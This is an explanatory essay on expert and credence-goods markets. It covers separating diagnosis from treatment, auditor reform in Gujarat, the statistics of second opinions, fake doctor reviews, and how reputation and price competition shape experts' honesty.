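The client pays 8 whatever she reports, so she has no reason to lie. A diagnostician who recommends the expensive treatment to everyone earns 2 per client. If he recommends the cheap one to everyone, he receives 6 half the time and pays 2 the other half, which also averages 2. Careful diagnosis earns him 3.6 on average, or 2.6 after the cost of his effort, so he does best by being careful. The repairer carries out the treatment the diagnostician prescribes, and the client can see that he has done so.

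The client needs a second expert because delay harms her. If waiting did her no harm, she could pay a single expert a fixed price and require him to fix any failure for free. He would then bear the whole cost of a wrong diagnosis.

The arrangement fails if the two experts can secretly pay each other. When the cheap treatment fails, the repairer receives 10 for work that costs him 5, counting the later treatment at half its cost. He would therefore like the diagnostician to skip the examination and prescribe the cheap treatment for everyone. This would cost the diagnostician 0.6 per client and earn the repairer an extra 2.25, so a bribe of 1 would leave both better off. The client would lose 0.5 on average and would have done better to stay at home. Bester and Dahm assume such deals are impossible, but acknowledge that experts who could make them undetected would act like a single expert.

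### Separate doctors in the laboratory

*Separation of prescription and treatment in health care markets* (Greiner, Zhang and Tang, 2017) tested a simpler kind of separation. In the basic version of the experiment, participants playing doctors both prescribed and provided the treatment, and they often overtreated. In another version, one doctor had to diagnose and prescribe for free, and a different doctor provided the treatment.

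Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that separating diagnosis from treatment reduced overtreatment by 26 percent but increased undertreatment by 19 percent. Efficiency rose by only 5 percent, which was not statistically significant. The theory did not predict any undertreatment, since the prescribing doctor earned nothing from the treatment either way. But that doctor also had no financial reason to prescribe enough, and some may have wanted to save the patient money.

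When each doctor could set a price, the two fees together often came to more than the patient could expect to gain from treatment, so patients stayed away and efficiency fell. Separation can therefore create a pricing problem even when the second expert doesn't repeat any of the first one's work.

### Doctors who sell drugs and scans

Outside the laboratory, much of the evidence comes from doctors who profit from the drugs they prescribe. Iizuka estimated how much demand would fall if Japanese doctors earned no markup on drugs, but this is a forecast based on how they responded to profit margins. A ban on doctors selling drugs could have a different effect, for instance if they made up the lost income in other ways.

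Patients can sometimes separate diagnosis from treatment themselves. The doctors in Lu's experiment stood to profit only if the patient seemed likely to buy the drugs from their own hospital, so a patient who says she will take her prescription elsewhere removes much of the doctor's reason to inflate it. But overtreatment is also common where independent pharmacies fill the prescriptions, perhaps because doctors want to please their patients or are generous with an insurer's money.

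Some American doctors moved in the opposite direction by buying their own MRI scanners. In *Acquisition of MRI equipment by doctors drives up imaging use and spending* (2010), Laurence Baker studied orthopaedists and neurologists who started billing for scans between 1999 and 2005. According to *Imaging use and spending climb when docs own MRIs* (Deshchenko, 2010), he used a random fifth of these specialists' Medicare claims. After orthopaedists began billing for scans, the number of scans within 30 days of a patient's first visit rose by about 38 percent. Spending on the patients' other care rose too.

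Some of the extra scans may have been useful, since patients are more likely to have a scan if they can get it in the same building. Doctors who expected to order more scans also had more reason to buy a scanner. But we would also expect an increase if profit influenced their decisions, and an unnecessary scan can lead to further treatment. Newswise's *When doctors own or lease MRI back scans and surgery more likely* describes research linking doctors' access to a scanner to both scans and back surgery.

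The Stark Law generally prohibits American doctors from referring patients for services such as radiology to businesses in which they have a financial interest. It exempts services within their own practice, on the reasoning that doctors can coordinate care better when they provide it together. Newswise notes that people have interpreted this exception to include scanners located elsewhere that doctors lease one scan at a time. These doctors still profit from the referral, but their patients get little of the convenience that might justify it.

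Doctors in different practices can also restore the conflict of interest through referral payments. If a surgeon pays a family doctor for each patient referred, the family doctor profits from recommending surgery without performing it. Financial advisers who earn commissions on other companies' funds have the same conflict. *Referrals in Healthcare Markets* notes that all major Western healthcare markets ban referral payments, although some economic models suggest that they could increase efficiency. Without a payment, a family doctor who loses income by referring a patient may keep someone who needs a specialist. If the payment is large, however, the doctor may refer everyone.

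### Who should choose the checker?

An inspector who sells no repairs can still have a reason to lie if the business he inspects chooses and pays him. Companies usually hire the accountants who audit them, and many bond issuers pay for their own credit ratings. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

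Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to send the regulator a yearly report from a certified auditor. The auditor visits in three seasons and measures pollutants in the factory's air emissions and waste water. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three consecutive years, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports.

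These safeguards did not work. Factories paid about $480 for an audit on average, but a proper one cost around $800 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors probably did not take all the measurements. A factory could look for an auditor who would promise a good result, much as a driver can take a car to a lenient inspector.

The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

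- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- They sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' measurements. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not when they would happen.
- In the second year, they tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

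Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also ran back-checks at some of the other factories to see how accurate ordinary audits were. The contrast was clearest for particles in boiler smoke, where many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit.

| Readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Factory chose and paid the auditor | 73% | 19% |
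| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

In the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93 percent of factories met the limit for particles, but the back-checks found that only 41 percent did. Across all pollutants, auditors overstated the share of readings within the limits by 29 percentage points. The reform reduced the overstatement to about 5 points.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Under the new rules, these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit, so the reform did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors.

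### Did the air and water get cleaner?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reformed system, where a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group increased the estimated reduction, which fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings.

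The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions because they had the most to fear from an accurate report, but they often remained above the legal limits, so the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The regulator threatened to close a factory or cut off its utilities over 70 percent of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10 percent of the time when it was under one and a half times the limit. Honest audits would probably have achieved much less if the regulator had ignored them.

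Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300. These figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how much damage pollution does and leave out some of the factories' costs.

### Which part of the reform mattered?

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If auditors had received higher pay without back-checks, they could have kept the money or passed some of it back to the factories. Back-checks would have had less effect if factories still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would have brought in business. Random assignment would have achieved little if the fee had been too low to cover real measurements.

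Some separate evidence supports paying auditors for accuracy. Pollution readings in the reformed group fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. The comparison group did not show the same jump. But the researchers did not randomise the bonus separately, so something else that changed at the start of the second year could have contributed.

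Back-checks work here because a second team can measure the same chimney or waste pipe soon afterwards. Where a second measurement is impossible, a planted test might work instead. Duflo and colleagues mention a 2012 model by the economist Rahman in which the principal secretly changes something at random and sees whether the agent reports it.

Back-checkers also need a reason to be honest. The engineering colleges in Gujarat were not allowed to audit these factories, so a factory could not reward them with future audits. It could still have bribed them, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might begin to collude with auditors if the system ran for longer than two years. Changing checkers often would make such deals harder, but where the job takes time to learn, checkers would spend more of their time learning it. Duflo and colleagues suggest that financial auditors might need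 assignments longer than a year because they first have to learn the company's books.

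## When is a second opinion worth having?

The regulator in Gujarat could send a second team to measure the same chimney. A driver with a leaking cooler can similarly ask another mechanic. She can't judge the second answer any better than the first, but she can see whether the two agree.

### How much does agreement prove?

Suppose two mechanics each say whether a car needs a new cooler, and each is wrong 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be right on about 64 of every 100 cars and both wrong on about 4. They agree on those 68 cars, so when they agree, they are wrong about 6 percent of the time.

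Real experts tend to make mistakes on the same cases. The symptoms may be misleading, both mechanics may have learned the same bad rule of thumb, or both may profit from selling coolers. If *e* is each expert's error rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the chance that an agreed answer is wrong is

(*e*² + *ρe*(1 − *e*)) / (1 − 2(1 − *ρ*)*e*(1 − *e*))

The numerator is the chance that both are wrong, and the denominator is the chance that they agree. If the correlation between the mechanics' errors is 0.5, then when one is wrong, the other is also wrong 60 percent of the time, and when they agree, they are wrong about 14 percent of the time.

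| Out of 100 cars | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 12 |
| Mechanics disagree | 32 | 16 |
| Agreed answers that are wrong | 4 of 68 (6%) | 12 of 84 (14%) |

Correlated errors make the mechanics agree more often, so the driver will feel reassured more often, even though their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. If the correlation is 1, the second answer adds no information, and two copies of the same AI system might come close to that.

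When the mechanics disagree, the driver knows only that one of them is wrong. If she chooses between them by tossing a coin, she will be wrong 20 percent of the time overall, the same as if she had asked only one mechanic. The second opinion helps only if she has a better way to settle disagreements. If the mechanics' errors are independent, asking a third to settle them would cut her overall error rate to about 10 percent.

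The formula also averages over both possible answers, but agreement that a car has a rare problem deserves less trust. If only one car in ten needs a new cooler, two independent mechanics who both recommend one will be wrong 36 percent of the time. The second opinion still helps a lot, because a single mechanic's recommendation would be wrong 69 percent of the time.

Agreement is stronger evidence when the question has many possible answers. If a mechanic who makes a mistake is equally likely to pick any of ten wrong parts, two independent mechanics who name the same part will be wrong less than 1 percent of the time.

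### Why some carelessness remains

So far the error rate has been fixed, but experts can often lower it by working harder. Pesendorfer and Wolinsky (2003), in *Second Opinions and Price Competition*, modelled a market in which a correct diagnosis takes effort that the client cannot see, and the client may collect several opinions. In a closely related model, with equations given by Schneider (2017) in *Determinants of Human Cooperation*, a careful expert always finds the right repair and a careless one always names a wrong one. There are so many possible repairs that two wrong answers never match, so a client who waits for two matching answers always gets the right repair.

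Suppose the right repair is worth $150 to the client and costs her $60. Each opinion costs her another $20 in fees and trouble, and a careful diagnosis costs the expert $10 in effort.

| Experts who are careful | Client's average gain if she buys after one opinion | Client's average gain if she waits for two that match |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $70 | $50 |
| 80% | $40 | $40 |
| 50% | −$5 | $10 |

If all experts were careful, nobody would pay for a second opinion. But an expert whose clients never check can skip the diagnosis, save $10 and still make the sale, so all experts would become careless. Clients would then have a reason to check, or to not consult an expert at all.

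The market can settle where 80 percent of diagnoses are careful, because clients then do equally well whether they check or not. Experts must also do equally well whether they are careful or not, which happens when one client in six checks. Those clients visit 2.5 experts on average, so they make up a third of the people an expert sees. A careful diagnosis gives the expert an even chance of selling each of them a $60 repair. Averaged over all his visitors, that chance is worth $10, which is what the effort costs him. The other five clients in six buy after one opinion, and a fifth of them get the wrong repair.

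Low prices can destroy this balance. An expert who diagnoses carefully sells to only half of the clients who check, so if the repair cost less than $20, careful diagnosis would not be worth the effort even if every client checked. Pesendorfer and Wolinsky found that price competition conflicts with diagnostic effort in this way, and that limiting the competition can make the market more efficient. Expensive opinions are also a problem. If each one cost more than $26 in this example, or about 17 percent of what the right repair is worth, no client would wait for a match.

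### Why fraud can persist when patients check

Sülzle and Wambach (2002), in *Insurance in a Market for Credence Goods*, showed that when some experts know the right answer and lie about it, the same market can settle at very different levels of fraud.

In an example that follows their equations, half of patients have a small problem and half have a big one. A small problem costs the doctor $200 to treat and is priced at $1,000, while a big one costs $2,000 to treat and is priced at the same amount. A doctor who treats a small problem earns $800 if he bills honestly and $1,800 if he bills it as a big one. Insurance covers 80 percent of the bill, so a patient who avoids a false diagnosis saves $200. Seeing another doctor costs her $30 in time and trouble, and she accepts whatever the second doctor tells her.

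One possible outcome is that every doctor cheats and every patient accepts, since another doctor would only repeat the lie. The table shows the two outcomes with partial cheating and how they change if the patient has to pay 30 percent of the bill.

| | Patient pays 20% | Patient pays 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Low fraud: small problems diagnosed as big | 25% | 13% |
| Low fraud: patients who reject a first diagnosis of a big problem | 65% | 60% |
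| High fraud: small problems diagnosed as big | 60% | 77% |
| High fraud: patients who reject a first diagnosis of a big problem | 83% | 97% |

A doctor cannot tell whether a patient has already seen someone else. When fraud is low and patients pay 20 percent, only 14 percent of the patients he sees with small problems are on a second visit, compared with a third when fraud is high. Patients on a second visit will accept any diagnosis, so widespread cheating makes it safer for each doctor to cheat, even though more patients reject their first diagnosis.

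Making patients pay more of the bill reduces cheating by doctors in the low-fraud market, although patients check slightly less. In the high-fraud market, it increases both checking and cheating. An insurer might instead expect it to keep doctors honest by making patients check more.

Clients may also seek second opinions for reasons other than suspicion. *Search in Credence Goods Markets* (Liu and Moriya, 2025) starts from Wolinsky's 1993 finding that otherwise identical experts cannot all be honest if a second opinion costs anything. If they were all honest, nobody would seek a second opinion, and an expert could lie without being caught. In Liu and Moriya's model, clients also care about things like a doctor's manner. A patient who dislikes her doctor may try another and discover by accident that the first one lied. If a second opinion costs little enough and lying isn't too profitable,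 this risk can keep every expert honest. A website that matches patients with doctors they will like can therefore increase cheating, because fewer patients will see a second doctor.

*Search and Competition in Expert Markets* (2026) presents a model in which lowering the cost of searching among experts can increase both cheating and prices, but once that cost is low enough, competition forces every expert to be honest.

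### Second opinions in the laboratory

*Second opinions in markets for expert services* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2016) found that overtreatment fell significantly when clients could pay for a second opinion. When second opinions were made cheaper, clients sought more of them, but overtreatment did not fall further. The market became more efficient only when second opinions were cheap, because otherwise the cost of the extra visits used up what clients saved by avoiding unnecessary treatment. Schneider notes that participants sought fewer second opinions than theory predicted, and suggests that the threat of one may be enough to restrain experts.

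Clients may do better to research their problem before seeing an expert than to get a second opinion afterwards. *Personal research, second opinions, and the diagnostic effort of experts* (Prasad, Liu and Agarwal, 2019) compared the two in experiments with 244 participants. Experts put in more effort, and the market was more efficient, when clients could do their own research than when clients could get a second opinion or had no information. Clients also preferred doing research. But in these experiments one expert diagnosed the problem and another treated it, so the diagnostician had less reason to exploit a client's wrong guess than the German repair shops did.

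The prospect of a second opinion can make the first one worse. In four experiments, *Conflicted Advice and Second Opinions* (Sah and Loewenstein) found that advisers with a conflict of interest gave more biased advice when they knew a second opinion was available. The bias grew if they knew the second opinion was poor and shrank if they knew it was good. Advisers may feel less responsible for a client who can go elsewhere, and a good second adviser is more likely to expose their bias.

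### Why mentioning an earlier opinion might backfire

Results in the field have been less encouraging. The Zurich dentists behaved much the same whether or not the patient said he was waiting for another opinion. In *On the value of second opinions*, Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of mentioning an opinion the customer already had. Their undercover customers visited 103 computer repair shops in four German cities, each bringing a desktop computer that would not start because two memory modules were broken. Some said only that they had bought the computer used. Others added that another shop had found a hardware problem, which was true, or that it had declared the computer beyond repair, which was false.

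| What the customer mentioned | Successful repairs | Average price of a successful repair |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier opinion | 25 of 33 (76%) | €189 |
| A hardware problem | 23 of 34 (68%) | €212 |
| A computer beyond repair | 27 of 34 (79%) | €242 |

Mentioning an earlier opinion did not significantly change the success rate, but the experiment included so few shops that it could have missed a fairly large effect. Prices were about 20 percent higher on average with an earlier opinion than without one. Most of the evidence for an increase comes from cases where the opinion was false, because the difference for the true opinion could easily be due to chance.

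Bindra and colleagues offer two explanations. A shop may assume that a customer on a second visit will accept whatever it recommends, as Sülzle and Wambach's patients do, or it may think that a customer who repeats a false diagnosis is naive. A shop might also feel entitled to charge more for saving a computer that a rival had written off.

The customers left their computers for repair without waiting for a diagnosis, so the shops had little reason to fear losing the job. The experiment therefore tests the effect of mentioning an earlier opinion, but doesn't measure the benefit of comparing two diagnoses. A client who wants to compare them has another reason to keep the first to herself, because a second expert who hears it may adjust his own diagnosis towards it. The more the two diagnoses depend on each other, the weaker the evidence from their agreement.

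### Do second opinions improve medical care?

Medical second opinions often differ from the first. MPR News' *Second opinions are often sought, but their value isn't clear* (2015) describes a review of published research in which between 10 and 62 percent of second opinions led to major changes in diagnosis or treatment. It also reports that more than 40 percent of nearly 6,800 second opinions from one service changed the diagnosis or treatment. The service, Best Doctors, is offered by some American companies to their employees.

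In 2017, Mayo Clinic researchers studied patients whose doctors, nurse practitioners or physician assistants had referred them for a second opinion. The final diagnosis was distinctly different in 21 percent of cases and more precise in another 66 percent, according to KevinMD (2021), a website where doctors write about medicine. Diagnosis cost significantly more in the cases where the answer changed (Mayo Clinic, 2017).

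A second opinion can change a diagnosis without improving it. Two doctors who were each right 80 percent of the time, with independent errors, would disagree in about a third of yes-or-no cases. Hardeep Singh, a patient safety researcher, told Newsday that we don't know whether the first or the second diagnosis was right, or whether both were wrong. The Mayo specialists probably had an advantage over the people who referred the patients, but those patients had unusually puzzling symptoms, so we can learn little about routine care from the figures.

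Second opinions can look better in a model than in practice if the model is built on the assumption that patients can recognise the correct diagnosis. Healthcare Economist, a blog, describes a simulation in which half of first diagnoses were wrong. A second opinion reduced the error rate to 26 percent, and a third reduced it to 16 percent. If two doctors each erred half the time, independently, both would be wrong in 25 percent of cases, so patients could get the error rate down to 26 percent only by nearly always recognising the right diagnosis when either doctor gave it. Pooling several opinions relies less on the patient's judgement. Khoong cites a study of more than 1,500 simulated cases in which the combined diagnosis of several doctors was more accurate than individual doctors' diagnoses.

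The best evidence on requiring second opinions comes from Latin America. Fernando Althabe and colleagues (2004) ran a randomised trial with 34 hospitals in five countries and almost 150,000 births. In half of the hospitals, a doctor who wanted to perform a non-emergency caesarean first had to consult another doctor. The rule reduced the caesarean rate by about 7 percent relative to the other hospitals, though the true reduction could have been anything from almost nothing to about 14 percent. There was no apparent harm to mothers or babies. Because the hospital required the consultation, patients did not have to doubt their doctor, find another one or decide between them.

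### What if the expert is unskilled or doesn't try?

A second opinion helps less if the second expert is careless too, and people playing experts in laboratory experiments often are. *Diagnostic uncertainty and insurance coverage in credence goods markets* (Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 576 students in which some of the experts could choose how accurate a diagnosis to buy. Participants would have earned the most in total if these experts had always bought a perfect diagnosis. The experts did so only 14 percent of the time, and bought no diagnosis 18 percent of the time. They spent less on diagnosis when the client had insurance.

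An accurate diagnosis did not guarantee good advice either. In other versions of the experiment, the researchers fixed the accuracy of the diagnosis. Experts followed it 77 percent of the time when it was always right and 70 percent of the time when it was right in 70 percent of cases.

Skilled experts may make less effort than unskilled ones. In Schneider's model, a skilled expert sometimes finds the right answer without trying, so he risks less by not trying when a client wants two matching opinions. More clients therefore have to seek a second opinion before he will make the effort. In a laboratory test by Schneider and Bizer, skilled experts put significantly less effort into diagnosis than unskilled ones. Having more skilled experts in the market improved efficiency when prices were fixed, but made almost no difference when experts competed on price.

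Better diagnosis can also fail to help clients. Liu and colleagues found that a small improvement in weak experts' skill does not help if every expert gives all clients the same treatment whatever the diagnosis, although a large enough improvement guarantees an efficient outcome. *Second opinions and diagnostic uncertainty in expert markets* (Baumann and Rasch, 2024) presents a model in which experts who become better at recognising minor problems may make more fraudulent recommendations for major treatment. This can cancel out the benefit of better diagnosis, and clients seek second opinions no more often than before.

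### Should a client go back after a failed repair?

Most of these models end once the client has bought a treatment. In *Doing Less for More* (Xu, Lim and colleagues, 2025), a client whose problem persists can return to the same expert or find a new one. Returning is easier, and a dishonest expert can exploit this by selling her a repair that he knows will not work, which she readily accepts because it is cheap. When the repair fails, she comes back and he sells her the expensive one she needed from the start. The same expert may also sell expensive repairs to clients with minor problems.

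When more experts are honest, clients can end up worse off, as in Fong and colleagues' model, but here the reason is that the remaining dishonest experts cheat more. Clients do better if each expert can see the client's earlier diagnoses. The German repair shops heard only a customer's remark and had no record of what the other shop had found or done, so their higher prices do not necessarily contradict this result.

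A client whose cheap repair has just failed has a particular reason to consult another expert. The first expert now stands to profit from the failure, and a second opinion costs least relative to the money at stake when the next recommendation is an expensive repair. One failure is only weak evidence of fraud, because an honest expert may also have tried the cheap repair first because it was likely to work.

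## Do reputation and customer reviews keep experts honest?

Customers can't punish bad work they don't notice, so a garage that replaces working parts might have as good a reputation as an honest one. Some of the evidence fits this. The mechanics in Schneider's study diagnosed his car no better when he seemed likely to become a regular customer, and in the 2011 laboratory market, clients who could recognise their sellers traded more but did not get better repairs. However, online ratings of German computer shops were informative.

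### Better ratings, lower prices

Kerschbamer and colleagues tested whether customers' guesses affected repair bills, then looked up the shops' ratings and found that badly rated shops had charged more. To check this, they then had undercover customers take laptops with the same loosened memory modules to 58 shops in Berlin, each with at least three reviews on Yelp and Google. Every shop fixed the laptop, but the better-rated half charged €43.48 on average and the worse-rated half €59.52. With so few shops, the difference was only just statistically significant.

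The result could have gone the other way, since a shop with a good name might charge extra for it, as some sellers on eBay do. Customers always see the price, so the result may also only mean that they give cheap shops more stars. To find out what reviewers cared about, two research assistants each coded about 3,000 reviews. Reviewers praised friendliness in 36 percent of them, competence in 33 percent, low prices in 26 percent and a successful repair in 25 percent. Complaints were much rarer, but rudeness and failed repairs lowered a shop's rating the most. In the earlier experiment, the badly rated shops had also overcharged most when a customer guessed the wrong fault or named a high price limit, which suggests that they were taking advantage of customers' ignorance and were not just expensive.

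Friendliness can be a clue to honesty if the same cause produces both. An owner who wants customers to come back may greet them politely, finish on time and send an honest bill, while one who doesn't care may do none of these. But the clue is only useful as long as dishonest experts don't imitate it. A shop can do that by hiring a charming receptionist, which is easier than hiding a failed repair.

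In medicine, ratings can be unrelated to hidden quality. *Picking a Physician?*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a comparison of doctors' ratings on Vitals.com with the health of their patients who had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting lung condition. Highly rated doctors were just as likely as others to have patients with below-par results. A doctor's quality is harder to judge than a laptop's because the course of a chronic disease depends on many things besides the doctor.

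Schniter and colleagues found a similar problem in an online experiment where buyers could see earlier buyers' ratings of an expert. When diagnoses and services were perfectly reliable, experts gave less dishonest advice if buyers could rate them. When either was unreliable, ratings neither reduced dishonesty nor made the market more efficient. Buyers gave experts poor ratings for bad luck, and later buyers avoided those experts. These findings may not be settled, because Erlei and Meub (2024), in *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets*, describe a 2023 version of the study as finding that reputation still improved efficiency.

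### Reviews that experts write themselves

Ratings are also worth money, which gives experts a reason to fake them. Schniter and colleagues cite an estimate that an extra star on Yelp is associated with 9 percent more revenue. Yelp uses software to select the reviews it considers reliable, and in Berlin it recommended only 23 percent of all reviews. Of the reviews it did not recommend, 76 percent gave five stars, compared with 54 percent of the recommended ones.

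Kerschbamer and colleagues estimate that a shop with three positive reviews recommended by Yelp charged about €12 less than a similar shop with one. But a shop with three positive reviews that Yelp had filtered out charged about €10 more than a similar shop with one. We would expect this if the shops that overcharged were planting positive reviews, although the researchers did not know who had written each review. On Google, which did not separate reliable from unreliable reviews, positive reviews were associated with lower prices, but negative reviews did not predict prices.

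Researchers rarely know for certain which reviews are fake, but they did in a study described in Simon Fraser University's *Fake doctor reviews trusted more than real ones, SFU study finds* (2026). They collected 35,000 reviews of doctors in India from 2015 to 2017, on a platform that invited patients to write a review after an appointment. Doctors and clinic staff had used a security flaw to post reviews themselves, sometimes posing as patients. The researchers confirmed that 8,313 of the reviews, almost a quarter, were fake, though the flaw may have made faking easier there than on other sites.

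In a random sample of 5,000 physician reviews, the fakes were longer and had more detail about symptoms, diagnoses and drugs. They also received more "helpful" votes and higher trustworthiness scores. The votes came from real users, but the trustworthiness scores came from language models standing in for readers, according to Medical Economics' *Patients trust fake physician reviews more than real ones, study finds* (2026). The votes are therefore better evidence that the fakes fooled people.

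Frauds can provide personal detail more easily than real patients, who may not want strangers to know about a rash, for example. Yet readers look for such detail because it seems hard to invent. Aishwarya Deep Shukla, who led the study, recommends that platforms link each review to a real appointment while keeping the patient anonymous. Warnings may also help. Kerschbamer and colleagues cite a large online experiment in which a banner that warned shoppers about fake reviews and advised them on how to avoid being influenced reduced the harm to shoppers by 44 percent.

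### What do customers reward?

Even an accurate reputation can encourage bad work if customers want something other than good work. California drivers must have a private garage certify that their car's exhaust is clean enough, usually every two years. A garage can profit by failing a car and selling the repair. Drivers get little personal benefit from cleaner exhaust and mostly want to pass.

*How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard 2001) found that drivers were 30 percent more likely to return to a garage where their car had passed inspection than to one where it had failed. Hubbard estimated that failing one more car a month would eventually cost a garage about $47 a month in inspection profits. Inspectors responded by helping cars pass. They could, for example, warm up the engine before the test or be lenient about the equipment under the hood. Hubbard compared their results with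 roadside inspections by state officials and estimated that this help had cut the failure rate from about 40 percent to about 20 percent. New-car dealers were not lenient with recent models, because repairs were often under warranty and failing would have cost the driver little.

Reputation protected these drivers from unnecessary repairs, but it harmed everyone who breathed the exhaust. It had this effect even though the state sent undercover officials with cars designed to fail and cited inspectors who passed them. Hubbard thinks reputation was powerful because drivers could easily switch garages and suspected that some were much more helpful than others. He expects it to be weaker in medicine, where changing doctors is harder and patients are less sceptical.

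Patients may also reward treatment that does them no good. Oyarzun, Friesen and colleagues note in *How getting a second car mechanic's opinion can stop you being ripped* (2023) that patients who receive antibiotics are more likely to choose the same doctor next time. In *The Cost of Satisfaction* (2012), Fenton and co-authors studied about 52,000 American adults. The most satisfied quarter spent about 9 percent more on health care than the least satisfied quarter and were 26 percent more likely to die during follow-up. The researchers adjusted for differences in health, but they could not rule out that sicker people see their doctors more often and come to appreciate them more. The study therefore shows that satisfied patients are not necessarily well treated, but it does not show that pleasing patients harms them.

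### The mechanic who is afraid to replace an engine

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) showed that an expert's concern for his reputation can destroy the market even if he is honest. To illustrate the reasoning, suppose half of cars need a tune-up and half need a new engine, and customers can't tell which, even after the repair. The right repair leaves a customer $100 better off, and the wrong one leaves her $250 worse off. An honest mechanic wants every customer to get the right repair, while a dishonest one always replaces the engine. Customers initially think there is a 20 percent chance that the mechanic is dishonest. They can see which repairs he has done, but not whether the cars needed them.

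A visit to a dishonest mechanic costs a customer $75 on average, so she will stay home if she thinks the chance that the mechanic is dishonest is above 57 percent. After one engine replacement, that chance rises from 20 to 33 percent. It reaches 50 percent after two in a row and 67 percent after three. But a single tune-up would prove that the mechanic is honest, because a dishonest one never does tune-ups.

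Suppose an honest mechanic has replaced two engines and the third customer needs a new engine as well. If he replaces it, nobody will visit him again. If he does a useless tune-up, he harms this customer but can go on to help many others. He will do the tune-up as long as he expects enough future customers.

The third customer expects a tune-up from an honest mechanic whatever her car needs, and a new engine from a dishonest one. Either way she has an even chance of getting the wrong repair, so she stays at home. The mechanic now loses his business after two engine replacements instead of three, so he has the same reason to avoid the second one. The second customer therefore stays at home too, and by the same reasoning so does the first. The mechanic gets no customers, although they all think he is probably honest.

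In *When is Reputation Bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2002) identify the key conditions for this result. Customers must be free to stay away, and anything the expert could do to make a visit worthwhile must risk making him look bad. The result also depends on each customer thinking only about her own repair. Ely and Välimäki found that the market can survive if customers care about the future too. A taxi company with a hundred cars might accept a few suspicious engine replacements to find out whether a mechanic is honest.

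Grosskopf and Sarin tested the theory in the laboratory in 2010, with some experts who gained when their customers did and others who did not. *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2013) reports that experts always earned more when customers could see their past actions, even where the theory predicted that this would hurt the experts. Perhaps few customers think through several steps of other people's reasoning before choosing an expert.

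Experts may distort their advice to please clients even if the market doesn't collapse. Oyarzun and colleagues found that experts were more likely to overtreat clients who could get a second opinion, because they correctly expected these clients to like the extra attention. In Mimra, Rasch and Waibel's experiment, second opinions reduced overtreatment, so the effect of second opinions may depend on whether clients want to avoid a large bill or want reassurance.

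### Avoiding hard cases and useful tools

Surgeons face a similar problem when the public can see how many of their patients die. Suppose two surgeons are equally skilled, and each loses 2 percent of routine patients and 12 percent of difficult ones. If one takes only routine patients, that surgeon has a death rate of 2 percent, while the other, who takes 20 difficult patients in every 100, has a rate of 4 percent and looks half as good.

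New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on heart bypass surgery in the early 1990s. The states adjusted the death rates for how ill patients were, but surgeons could still see risks that the adjustment missed. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, found that the report cards helped match very ill patients with suitable hospitals, but also shifted surgery towards healthier patients. In the short run, spending rose and sicker patients did worse.

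Experts may also avoid tools that would make them more accurate. Erlei and Meub ran an online experiment in which some experts diagnosed correctly 75 percent of the time and others 50 percent. Clients could recognise each expert but didn't know who was skilled. After ten rounds, experts could rent an algorithm that raised their accuracy to as much as 90 percent. Clients could see who had rented it and paid a slightly higher price.

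The skilled experts were much less likely than the unskilled ones to rent the algorithm. When experts could instead pay to raise their own skill to the same level, both groups did so equally often. The difference also disappeared when only one round remained and experts had no future clients to impress. Erlei and Meub asked participants about their beliefs and found that the skilled experts who refused the algorithm tended to think clients would take its use as a sign of low ability.

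Refusing to use the algorithm could help clients identify the skilled experts, because the unskilled ones had more to gain from using it. But a client who chose a skilled expert because of the refusal still got a less accurate diagnosis than the algorithm could have provided.

### Why low prices weaken a reputation

An expert protects his reputation only if future clients are worth more to him than what he can gain now by cheating. Mimra and colleagues tested how price competition affects this, using the same costs and benefits as the 2011 laboratory market. In some versions the experts set their own prices, and in others the researchers fixed them at 4 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. Clients could see either their own past dealings with each expert or every client's, including whether each treatment had worked.

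| First nine rounds | Big problems undertreated | Overcharging |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prices, own history | 31% | 71% |
| Fixed prices, everyone's history | 24% | 41% |
| Experts set prices, own history | 58% | 78% |
| Experts set prices, everyone's history | 63% | 87% |

Experts cheated significantly more when they competed on price. After undertreating a client for the first time, they cut their average price for the expensive treatment from 7.30 to 6.04, and many clients came back. When prices were fixed, experts could not make up for bad work with a discount, and clients were less forgiving.

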